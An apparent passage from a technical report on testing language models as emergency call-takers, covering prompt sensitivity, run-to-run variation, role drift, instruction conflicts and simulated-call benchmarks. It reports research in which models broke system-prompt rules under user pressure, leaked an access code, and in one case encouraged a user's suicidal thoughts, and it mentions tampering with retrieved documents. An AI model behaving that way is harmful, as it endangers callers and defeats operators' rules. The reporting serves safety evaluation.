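Sensitivity that comes from scoring also matters to an emergency centre if its dispatch software is as rigid as the scoring program.

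Most of these studies used short prompts that left much of the job undefined. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variants, found that prompts with precise technical terms and explicit instructions tended to give more stable results. A full role prompt has more of both than a role statement, so it may be less sensitive to small changes. But it also gives a developer more room to add irrelevant details, such as the invented names that lowered scores in the tests of role statements.

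### The choice and order of past cases

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that changing only the order of a few examples in a prompt could take a model from near the best known results to random guessing. This happened even with the largest models of the time, and an order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another.

The effect is smaller in newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gave 15 models, most of them small, ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Scores had an average standard deviation of 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. GPT-5 nano, the only commercial model, was slightly more sensitive to the order than to the examples. These spreads are modest, but they matter when two systems differ by about 3 points, as the best fine-tuned model and Claude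 Sonnet 4.5 did on exact urgency levels.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) partly explains how the order of examples affects results. Some attention heads give more weight to examples near the end of the prompt, with the last position getting roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. Other heads counteract this, so shuffling twelve examples left the average result unchanged, but results for individual prompts can still differ. If the only past case about a collapsed patient comes first and eleven minor complaints follow it, the heads that favour later examples give it less weight than if it came last.

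On simple sorting tasks, the order of examples matters less as more are added, but for reasoning tasks with worked solutions, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that order mattered more as the number of examples grew.

### Identical prompts, different answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which should make the answer repeatable. But Atil and colleagues reported in 2024 that accuracy varied between runs of models set up to be deterministic.

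*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the main cause. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds intermediate results, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

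Average scores vary little between repeated runs, but decisions on single cases vary more. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), accuracy varied by 0.2 to 1.6 points over five runs. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 records twice. The totals were similar, but 8.3 per cent of the decisions changed.

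Triage at temperature 0 can be much more consistent between runs. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated 499 emergency patients twice and gave only two of them a different urgency level the second time. Gaber and colleagues saw no differences between runs in their preliminary tests, so they ran their final test only once.

The closest evidence to an emergency call-taker's job is *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-5.2 sort the same 50 notes from simulated telephone-triage calls into five urgency bands ten times. The first version used a short prompt that defined the possible decisions but included no triage guideline. The second added the relevant guideline to the prompt. In the third, the model answered each of the guideline's yes-or-no questions, and ordinary software chose the decision attached to the most urgent question answered "yes".

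| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Right on all 10 runs | Wrong on all 10 runs | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 65.8 | 28 of 50 | 12 | 10 |
| Guideline in the prompt | 91.8 | 43 of 50 | 1 | 6 |
| Guideline question by question | 96.6 | 47 of 50 | 0 | 3 |

Adding the guideline made the model both more accurate and more consistent. The test favoured this approach because the guideline's publisher wrote each case to test one of the guideline's questions. With the short prompt, the model made about 17 errors per run, 12 of them on cases it got wrong every time. A centre that checked only consistency could therefore mistake a repeated error for a reliable decision.

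### How to measure the variation

To measure sensitivity to wording, a centre can write several versions of its prompt and run the same test calls with each. If M_k is the score with version k, and there are K versions with an average score of M, the standard deviation is

S = √( Σ (M_k − M)² / (K − 1) )

If five versions of a prompt score 90, 92, 91, 93 and 84 per cent, their average is 90 and their standard deviation is 3.5 points. The centre should also look at the lowest score, because an edit that seems harmless could produce a prompt that scores that low. With a spread this wide, it would need to repeat its tests after every edit.

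Agreement between runs is the share of cases on which two identical runs give the same answer. Researchers sometimes report how many cases changed answer at least once, but that figure rises with the number of runs. If a model rates a call as priority 1 nine times out of ten and priority 2 otherwise, two runs disagree 18 per cent of the time, while ten runs include at least one disagreement 65 per cent of the time. For a dispatch centre, the 18 per cent figure is the chance that two identical calls would get different responses.

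When researchers repeat a test, they should compare what the model did on each run as well as whether it passed. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had small open models place hospital orders, running each of 50 tasks five times. Llama 3.1 8B, at temperature 0.7, placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 22 of these, the benchmark recorded the same failure every time. A dispatch test could similarly record "wrong" five times even if the model sent an ambulance to the wrong street on some runs and sent none on others.

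Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 to measure the chance that all k attempts at the same case succeed. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but not a caller, who gets only one attempt.

If each attempt independently has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.95^8, or about 0.66. The table compares three sets of cases with the same average.

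| Test cases | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every case succeeds 95% of the time | 95% | 0.66 |
| Half always succeed, half succeed 90% of the time | 95% | 0.72 |
| 95% always succeed, 5% never do | 95% | 0.95 |

The second figure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9^8. In all three rows, a centre would mishandle about 50 of 1,000 calls, and the chance that eight different, randomly chosen calls all go well is 0.66. pass^8 adds information about how the failures are distributed. In the first row, any type of call could fail, and about a third of the types would fail at least once in eight repeats. In the second, the centre could send the unreliable half to human call-takers if it could identify those calls. In the third, the model always fails on the same 5 per cent of cases, so the centre needs to correct the model's instructions or keep those calls away from it.

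To estimate pass^k for one case from n test runs with c successes, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. A case that succeeds on 9 of 10 runs gets C(9, 8) / C(10, 8) = 9/45, or 0.2, for k = 8. This is a rough estimate for a single case, so researchers average it over many. The tester must also reset the system between runs, so that an ambulance sent in one run is available again in the next.

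*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that passing every test run doesn't guarantee future success. A case with a true success rate of 74 per cent would still pass all ten runs about one time in 20.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, show how far average results and consistency can diverge in recent models. The models served simulated customers and staff in areas such as insurance and hotel bookings. They followed written policies of roughly 900 to 3,700 words, which are much closer to full role prompts than to role statements. The models attempted each of 507 tasks 20 times, and software checked the resulting records after every attempt.

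| Model | Average success (%) | Tasks passed on all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 231 | 147 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same average, but Opus succeeded every time on nearly twice as many tasks and failed every time on more than twice as many. A centre that could identify the tasks a model always handles well might prefer GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.4, even though Astra's average is lower.

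### Do fine-tuned models vary less?

Fine-tuning can make a small model much less sensitive to wording. Choi used LoRA to train the Qwen3 models on 10,000 examples, giving one group a short fixed instruction and another a longer, more detailed one, and then tested them with ten other wordings. The table shows the standard deviation over the ten wordings, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Short training instruction | Longer training instruction |
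|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The reductions for the two smaller models are statistically reliable, but neither change for the largest model is. The difference between the largest model's two fine-tuned versions is statistically reliable. The untrained models had no past cases in their prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning gives steadier results than a full role prompt would.

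Fine-tuning results also vary with the random seed, the starting number for a program's random choices. The seed determines the initial values of LoRA's matrices and the order of the training examples. Choi trained each model with three seeds. For the largest model, scores varied about a third as much between seeds as between wordings. Here too, models with similar average scores can make different decisions, so *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) also measures how often models trained with different seeds agree on the same case.

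In a separate test on product searches, which had its own set of instructions, Choi found that the scoring method could reverse the conclusion. Fine-tuning with one of those instructions seemed to increase the 8-billion-parameter model's sensitivity when the model wrote its answers, but to reduce it when software compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels. The model used a valid label more than 99.8 per cent of the time, so badly formatted answers can't explain the difference.

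### Remedies and what they cost

Keeping the prompt's format fixed takes almost no effort and prevents accidental changes from day to day. The centre still has to choose a good format and test it again when it changes models. It also can't control the caller's wording, so its test calls should describe the same emergency in several ways. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* reports that an automatic rewriting tool, which added precise terms and explicit instructions, cut the variance of results on programming tasks by up to 40.7 per cent, or about 23 per cent in standard deviation.

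Setting the temperature to 0 is free too, but *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that it could make LLM judges less accurate. To remove the remaining variation, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote software whose results do not depend on the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs. The same work took about 60 per cent longer, so a centre running its own model this way would need about 60 per cent more hardware.

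Voting over several runs can improve accuracy as well as consistency. If a model has a chance p of being right each time, the majority of three independent runs is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.9, a majority vote of three runs is correct with probability 0.972. In the earlier example where half the cases succeed 90 per cent of the time, voting would raise the average from 95 to 98.6 per cent and pass^8 from 0.72 to 0.90. It would not help cases that always fail, and it would make other cases with p below 0.5 worse. In *Rating Roulette*, the majority of three runs was more accurate on average than a single run. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that two runs per test case are enough to set limits on how much voting could help with a yes-or-no decision.

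A developer can also combine labels from differently worded prompts by vote. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), this raised the agreement of GPT-4o mini's labels from 0.71 with one prompt to nearly 0.9 with five and 0.95 with ten. Voting did not necessarily make the labels more correct.

The cost of voting rises in proportion to the number of runs. With the cached Gemini prompt described earlier, three votes on every request would raise the cost of a phone call from about $0.09 to $0.27. The runs can happen in parallel, as in the medical billing system in *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), so the caller need not wait much longer. Voting works better for choosing an urgency level than for choosing the next sentence to speak, because three good sentences may all be different.

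A stricter rule accepts an answer only when nearly all the runs agree. In *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that strict thresholds made answers to questions about clinical notes much more trustworthy but left some questions unanswered. For a yes-or-no decision that each run gets right with probability p = 0.9, three independent runs would all be right 72.9 per cent of the time and all be wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. A human call-taker would have to decide the other 27 per cent. The rule would not catch repeated errors like the 12 in Janiszewski and colleagues' test, because every run would give the same wrong answer.

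Selecting past cases carefully can reduce the effect of their order. *Delta-KNN* (2025) describes a similarity-based method for choosing examples to help a model detect Alzheimer's disease. Across all 24 orders of four examples, the method gave higher average accuracy and a smaller spread than other selection methods. But when the cases change with every caller, the provider can't cache that part of the prompt between calls.

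With a fixed set of cases, the centre can search for a good order instead. Li, Wang and colleagues found that on sorting tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to get within 2 per cent of the best available accuracy, and about 250 test examples were enough to choose between them. Testing 16 orders on 250 examples each would take 4,000 requests, or about $18 at the cached Gemini price. The centre would need to repeat the search for a different task, because the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set.

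## Does the role hold through long conversations and conflicting instructions?

Most of the tests described so far gave a model one request and graded one answer. An emergency call may take twenty exchanges or more, and the model has to keep its role until the ambulance arrives. Role drift, the weakening of a role or its rules as a conversation goes on, is hard to notice because each reply can look fine on its own.

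In the call about the collapsed father, the model might begin well by getting the address and asking whether he is awake. Then the daughter starts to cry, and the model tells her that she is doing well and that help is coming. She says she is frightened, and it tells her that anyone would be. These replies are kind, but the model has stopped asking protocol questions. It never finds out that the father's odd breathing is gasping, so it never gives instructions for chest compressions.

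### Fading attention to the system prompt

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) were among the first to measure drift, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a program to check the answer, for example by detecting its language. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt. It also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which could have come only from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 also drifted within eight rounds.

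The proposed explanation is that the system prompt receives less attention as the conversation grows. If an attention head weighted every token equally, a system prompt of s tokens in a context of t tokens would receive s/t of the attention. A 100-token prompt would receive half of the attention after 100 tokens of conversation and a tenth after 900.

Li and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to the prompt in one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply after each message from the other speaker. If the share fell only because the conversation was getting longer, it would also have fallen during the model's own replies. Using a simplified mathematical model of a transformer, they explain that the model's own words stay close to the prompt in activation space, while the other speaker's words lead away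 from it.

These measurements show only that fading attention and drift occur together. To test the link, the researchers raised the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and reduced the other shares to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent. The model then followed its system prompt better, which fits the idea that fading attention causes drift, but stronger settings also lowered its accuracy on MMLU. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler version that adds a constant to the instruction's attention scores. Like context tuning, both methods require access to the model's internals.

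The system prompts in the 2024 paper's examples are only a sentence or two long. A full 20,000-token role prompt would still make up 93 per cent of the context after 1,500 tokens of conversation, so dilution could hardly weaken it. But a single rule within it, such as the one about gasping, is only a few dozen tokens long and competes with the rest of the prompt as well as the caller's words.

### Roles over long conversations

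*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, as they played eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 exchanges. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and wanted help with ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip, in others. An LLM judge scored how well each reply fitted the character's knowledge, style and identity.

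In the interviews, the scores were significantly lower only near the end, but in the task conversations they were lower from the seventh exchange onward. Even the longest conversation filled less than three quarters of the context window, so the models had not run out of room. Their answers became more like those of the same model without a role, rather than erratic. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly.

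This result is worrying because an emergency call is a task conversation. But the role of emergency operator may be easier to keep than that of HAL 9000 planning a trip, because the operator's role and task are the same, while HAL's character has nothing to do with trip planning.

A model in the role of an operator is likely to become warmer if the role fades, because most chatbots are warm by default. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) measured this change in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*. They told DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to be helpful but distant and unemotional, then ran each model through 100 scripted conversations of 100 user messages each. An LLM judge scored every reply for empathic language on a seven-point scale.

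Over the first third of the conversations, the instruction lowered these scores by 2.6 to 3.2 points compared with each model's normal manner. The scores then rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points over the full 100 exchanges. The models returned towards their normal manner about twice as fast in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment.

The operator in the example drifted in the same direction, but the change Reani and colleagues measured was slow. If it was steady, about a fifth of it, or less than 0.2 points, would occur in a call of 20 exchanges. They also measured tone, not procedure, and a call-taker can be warm and still ask every question.

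Distressed users can change a model faster. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, recorded the activations of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters as they played 275 roles and as they answered normally. The assistant axis is the average for normal answers minus the average for the roles. It is a direction in the activations, and a model's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual behaviour as a helpful assistant.

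The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near their usual position in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

Much of this movement seems to have been a reaction to the user's latest message, which alone predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position on the axis. Practical requests kept models near their usual behaviour, while emotional disclosures moved them away. If a model acting as an emergency operator behaves similarly, asking the caller a concrete question may help keep the model on task, because the answer is more likely to be concrete too.

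Lu and colleagues used no system prompt, so they measured drift away from the default assistant, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that prompted characters drifted towards it. These findings are compatible, since a model can gradually drift from a prompted role to the default, and can also move away from the default when a conversation becomes emotional.

The amount of drift also depends on the model. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. Models from the same company differed widely. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off and that reminders of the goal reduced it. Even so, drift could settle at a level too high for an emergency line.

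### Facts that arrive a few at a time

A model can keep its role and still handle a conversation badly when the user gives the facts in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as programming and arithmetic, into short pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that two of his snowballs melt every 15 minutes.

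Fifteen models scored an average of 39 per cent lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole. When the same pieces came together in one message, the models kept about 95 per cent of their original score, so the rewording explained little of the drop.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (90th percentile) with its bad ones (10th percentile). The good runs were only 16 per cent worse than with the whole instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Even at temperature 0, the gap was still about 30 points.

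The models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those first answers. In the example call, a model that decides early on that the father has fainted might keep assuming so even after his daughter mentions gasping. But the models in this study had no instructions to ask questions before answering. A role prompt that lists the questions to ask and forbids guessing at a diagnosis addresses the main cause, and might reduce the loss considerably.

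Adding documents does not solve the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that every retrieval method it tested gave worse answers when the question came in pieces, and that answers worsened most with the method that did best on complete questions.

### A caller who refuses a question

Suppose the operator asks whether the father is breathing normally, and the daughter shouts at it to stop asking questions and send someone. The system prompt requires the operator to ask, so only her demand to stop asking conflicts with the centre's rules. A good call-taker would tell her that the ambulance is on its way, then ask again and explain that the answer could help her father.

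Companies train their models to resolve conflicting instructions using an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues set out in 2024. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) uses a version that puts the system prompt first, followed by the user's message, the conversation history, and text from tools such as search. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a similar "chain of command" in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, but notes that a model can still give too much weight to the user's request.

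*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to train a model to follow its system prompt when a user message conflicts with it. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrites half of a set of user messages to conflict with the system prompt. The model being trained reasons about how the instructions relate and earns a reward when it handles the message correctly. The other half contain no conflict, so the model can't succeed by ignoring users.

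Benchmarks generally test the instruction hierarchy by putting a rule in the system prompt, contradicting it in the user's message, and checking which one the model follows. Kariyappa and Suh inserted up to eight harmless exchanges between the rule and the contradiction. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all generally broke the system prompt's rules more often as the number of exchanges increased.

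The decline was steepest in a small test with Gemma 4. The system prompt included the line "Only respond in English", and the user eventually asked for a rewrite in French. Gemma followed the system prompt 61.7 per cent of the time after one exchange and never after eight. The rule was still available to the model, since it was almost always right when the researchers asked it separately whether the request conflicted with its instructions.

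The models' written reasoning showed three kinds of failure. Sometimes the model overlooked the rule, sometimes it identified both instructions but gave priority to the wrong one, and sometimes it reached the right conclusion but broke the rule anyway. For example, one model wrote that it must not reveal an access code, then included the code in an outline of its instructions. For the two open models, overlooking the rule accounted for a larger share of the failures as conversations got longer.

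Instructions about how to carry out a task, which make up most of an emergency protocol, may be especially hard to enforce. In one experiment in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), compliance with such instructions ranged from 26 per cent when they were in a tool's description to 65 per cent when they were repeated. Their content accounted for four times as much of the variation in compliance as their position did.

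None of these tests included a caller who refuses a safety question, and companies have released stronger models since. The hierarchy also determines only which instruction takes priority. If the house is on fire, the daughter has a good reason not to go back and check her father's breathing. The system prompt should specify when the operator may skip a question. Otherwise, a model that ranks its instructions perfectly could still give dangerous advice.

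Because a model takes instructions from text, stored past cases and retrieved documents are open to the same kind of tampering as the rescue drone's prompt. Models can't ignore every instruction in such text, because the task determines what counts as an instruction. A request in an email is only information if the user wants a summary, but it is something to act on if the user wants the model to answer the email. A centre should restrict who can edit its cases and documents, and record any changes.

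### Repeating the rules

The simplest remedy for drift is to restate the role during the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns (14 from each side). GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four LLM judges filled in a questionnaire about the student's symptoms, with a maximum score of 54. A falling score indicated drift.

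In four versions, the software repeated the full role description or added a two-sentence reminder of it, either on a fixed schedule or when the score had changed by a set amount. In a fifth version, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the first ratings and wrote a specific correction. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline after the second set of ratings, when it could first have an effect.

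| Method | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full role, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full role, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every method helped, but none stopped the drift. Waiting for signs of drift was not clearly better than following a fixed schedule. The effect of repeating the role wore off quickly. On the original schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings when the software had just repeated the full role, and fell by an average of 5.2 when it had not. However, the second figure includes the steep early decline.

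The 87 per cent figure overstates how well the specific corrections worked. Much of the fall from 26.6 to 18.9 happened before they could take effect, and the total fall was 61 per cent smaller than without any intervention. The model that wrote the corrections also received the ratings from the questionnaire used to measure the result, which gave this method an advantage. But a dispatch centre could use the same advantage, because it knows in advance which questions the operator has to ask.

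Repeating a long role prompt at the end of each request is expensive because text that follows new conversation can't come from the cache. At the Gemini prices used earlier, adding 20,000 tokens there would raise the cost of a request from about $0.0045 to $0.035. A 50-token instruction such as "Ask now whether he is breathing normally" would add less than a hundredth of a cent, and is closer to the method that worked best.

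### Summaries and fresh prompts

Software can also replace a long conversation with a summary, but *ContextEcho* found that this did not reliably undo drift. Restating the facts helps more when the model's earlier answers are gone. Laban and Hayashi tested this with GPT-4o on four tasks:

| How GPT-4o received the facts | Average score |
|---|---|
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 |
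| One piece per message, then all of them in a final message | 76.6 |
| All pieces in one message, with no earlier conversation | 90.9 |

The final message contained the same facts in the last two rows. The main difference is that in the third row, the context still included the model's earlier attempts, which seem to have lowered its score by about 14 points.

For emergency calls, this suggests keeping a separate record of the address, the patient's condition and the questions already asked. At each turn, the software could send the model the role prompt, this record and the caller's latest words instead of the full transcript. The operator would be less likely to build on its own early mistakes. But the model would not see any earlier detail missing from the record, so the centre would need to compare this design on test calls with one that sends the full transcript.

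### Checking each reply

Gemma could recognise conflicts that it failed to act on, so Kariyappa and Suh had models check their own work in a separate step. In one version, the model checks the conversation for a conflict while also preparing its reply. If it finds one, the software discards the reply and starts again with a warning. In the other version, the model checks its finished draft and rewrites it if the draft breaks a rule.

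Checking the draft worked best on rules about wording and format, reducing violations by 81 to 99 per cent in Gemma 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. But it increased the typical response time by 48 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the parallel check. The checks were less effective against an attacker who kept revising the message. For GPT-5.3, the parallel check cut successful attacks by 45 per cent and the draft check by 30 per cent.

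A general-purpose LLM judge may be a poor choice for this work. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that when a user's message conflicted with the system prompt, judges often preferred the answer that obeyed the user. Such a judge might approve of an operator that gave in to the shouting daughter.

A narrower check would test whether the operator has an answer yet about the father's breathing. The sample prompt's output format already includes a field for missing facts. Ordinary software could read that field after each reply and insert the next required question. The software should also keep its own checklist, because a model that has drifted from its role may stop filling in the field correctly.

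### Changing the model itself

An organisation that runs its own model can limit drift by adjusting the model's activations. Lu and colleagues set a minimum for a model's position on the assistant axis and pushed its activations back whenever they fell below it. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that used a role to get around the model's safety training, without lowering its scores on four other benchmarks. But the method keeps a model close to the default assistant, so an emergency centre would need to find a similar direction for its own operator role, if one exists.

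Fine-tuning can make some roles more consistent. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to play a patient, a student and a conversation partner, using an LLM judge's scores of whether each line fitted the role as the reward. Inconsistency fell by more than 55 per cent. The judge also supplied the final scores, so part of the gain may reflect the judge's scoring biases. These roles are also closer to the simulated callers used to train dispatchers than to the role of dispatcher.

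Training can also teach a model to wait until it has enough information before answering. *Found in Conversation* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to do this. On tasks like those of Laban and Hayashi, the model's accuracy rose from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent when the facts came in pieces.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a fine-tuned emergency operator, or any similar professional role, drifts less than the same role in a prompt. A fine-tuned role might drift less, because training builds it into the weights, which don't change as the conversation grows. But companies also train the default assistant role into their models, with far more data than an emergency centre could collect, and emotional conversations still moved three models away from that role within 15 turns. A centre that fine-tunes its operator would still need to test it on long, distressing calls and check its replies.

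## How are prompted emergency operators tested, and what was found?

Researchers test prompted emergency operators mainly with simulated calls and old records. Emergency centres already use AI on live calls, mostly routine ones. They usually publish the number of calls a system has handled, but rarely the number it got wrong.

### What a test can measure

A call can go well in one respect and badly in another, so it matters what a test measures.

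| Measure | In the call about the collapsed father | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | Did the model send an ambulance at priority 1? | How long the decision took |
| Protocol steps | Did it get the address and ask about his breathing? | Whether it acted on the answers |
| Under-triage and over-triage | Did it rate him as less or more urgent than he was? | Mistakes that leave the urgency level unchanged |
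| Usable advice | Could his daughter follow the instructions for compressions? | Whether an ambulance was on its way |
| Tone | Was the model calm and clear? | Whether the instructions were right |
| Faithfulness to the role | Did it sound like a call-taker throughout? | Whether it made good decisions |

The under-triage rate depends on which calls the tester counts. Suppose a centre receives 1,000 calls, 50 of them life-threatening, and a model rates 10 of those 50 too low. Its under-triage rate is 1 per cent of all calls but 20 per cent of life-threatening ones. Suppose it also gives top priority to 190 of the other 950 calls. Its over-triage rate is then 20 per cent of those 950, and 190 of its 230 top-priority ambulances go to people who don't need one.

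Averages over protocol steps can also mislead. If a model completes each of ten steps 95 per cent of the time, and omissions are independent, it completes all ten in only about 60 per cent of calls. Some steps also matter more than others. Never getting the address is a worse mistake than forgetting to have the caller unlock the front door.

A model can also identify a problem without recommending the right action. In an early test with 22 written emergencies, 20 of them about children, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis 94 per cent of the time. They reliably advised calling emergency services in only 12 of the 22.

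In *EMSDialog*, Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models follow a conversation about a cardiac arrest and give a diagnosis after each turn. The models made confident wrong guesses early and kept changing them. Timing needs to be measured separately because a test that checks only the final answer would miss these early errors, and an ambulance might already have left at the wrong priority.

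### Why role-play benchmarks say little about competence

Role-play benchmarks mostly measure faithfulness to a role. RoleLLM (Wang et al., 2023) covers 100 characters, mostly from films and television, and scores how closely a model's answers match reference answers that reflect each character's style and knowledge. PersonaGym (Samuel et al., 2024) uses 200 personas and 10,000 questions. LLM judges rate the answers from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether they fit how the persona would act and speak.

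An operator that calmly told the daughter to prop her father up in a chair might sound like a call-taker and score well, even though he has to lie flat for chest compressions. PersonaGym's results also suggest that playing a persona has little to do with general ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only about 3 per cent higher than GPT-3.5, a much weaker model. These benchmarks are better suited to simulated callers, whose job is to be convincing.

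### DispatchMAS: a model answers 100 simulated calls

DispatchMAS, Li and colleagues' call-taker system, is probably the closest published test to the running example. Language models play both sides of the call. The software starts with a patient from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and a model chooses who is calling. The options are the patient, a bystander, a relative or associate, several callers at once, someone who may have caused the emergency, or someone who speaks another language. The model rules out impossible choices, such as an unconscious patient phoning for help.

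The model then writes a short background story with the setting, the time of day and the visible symptoms. This keeps the caller from reciting a medical record. The caller model and the call-taker model both receive the same five transcripts of real 911 calls, which show the caller model how distressed people talk.

The classifier that picks the protocol runs again at every turn, so the system can correct a wrong choice. If the daughter says only that something is wrong with her father, the classifier could choose its fallback category, and the call-taker would keep asking questions. Once she says that he won't wake up, the classifier could switch to the protocol for unconscious patients, which includes danger signs and first-aid instructions.

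The call-taker works through the six phases of a call and can also request the police or fire service through a software function. In the study, a language model wrote those services' replies.

Four physicians with emergency training rated 100 simulated calls, answering seven questions about each. All four rated the same 20 of these calls.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the call-taker give advice? | Yes in 91% |
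| Was there enough advice? | Mostly 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Was the advice helpful? | Mostly 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Was the number of questions reasonable? | 3 out of 5 in 37% |
| Were the questions relevant? | Mostly 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Did it contact the right other services? | Yes in 94% |
| Did it tell the caller to call back if necessary? | Yes in 97% |

With 100 calls, the true rate behind the 94 per cent could be anywhere from about 87 to 98 per cent. The 91 per cent is harder to interpret, because the paper describes it in one place as a share of all calls and in another as a share of the calls that needed advice.

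None of the seven questions covers whether the model chose the right urgency level, recorded the right address or missed a life-threatening condition, so the physicians' ratings don't measure how often it under-triaged calls. Because the patients came from intensive-care records, the calls probably included few minor complaints that could have revealed over-triage.

Li and colleagues also used small programs to score the call-taker's language. The programs classed 90.4 per cent of it as emotionally neutral and none of it as impolite. Its average reading ease was 80.9, which is about right for a reader aged 11 to 13. The formula for this score, called Flesch reading ease, is

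206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

"Lay him flat on his back" has six words and six syllables, so it scores 116. "Leave him in his chair" has five words and five syllables, so it scores slightly higher, at 117, even though following it could be fatal for a man in cardiac arrest.

The paper also reports an average response time of 1.8 seconds for life-critical events. The researchers calculated this figure from the number of utterances in each conversation rather than measuring the delay.

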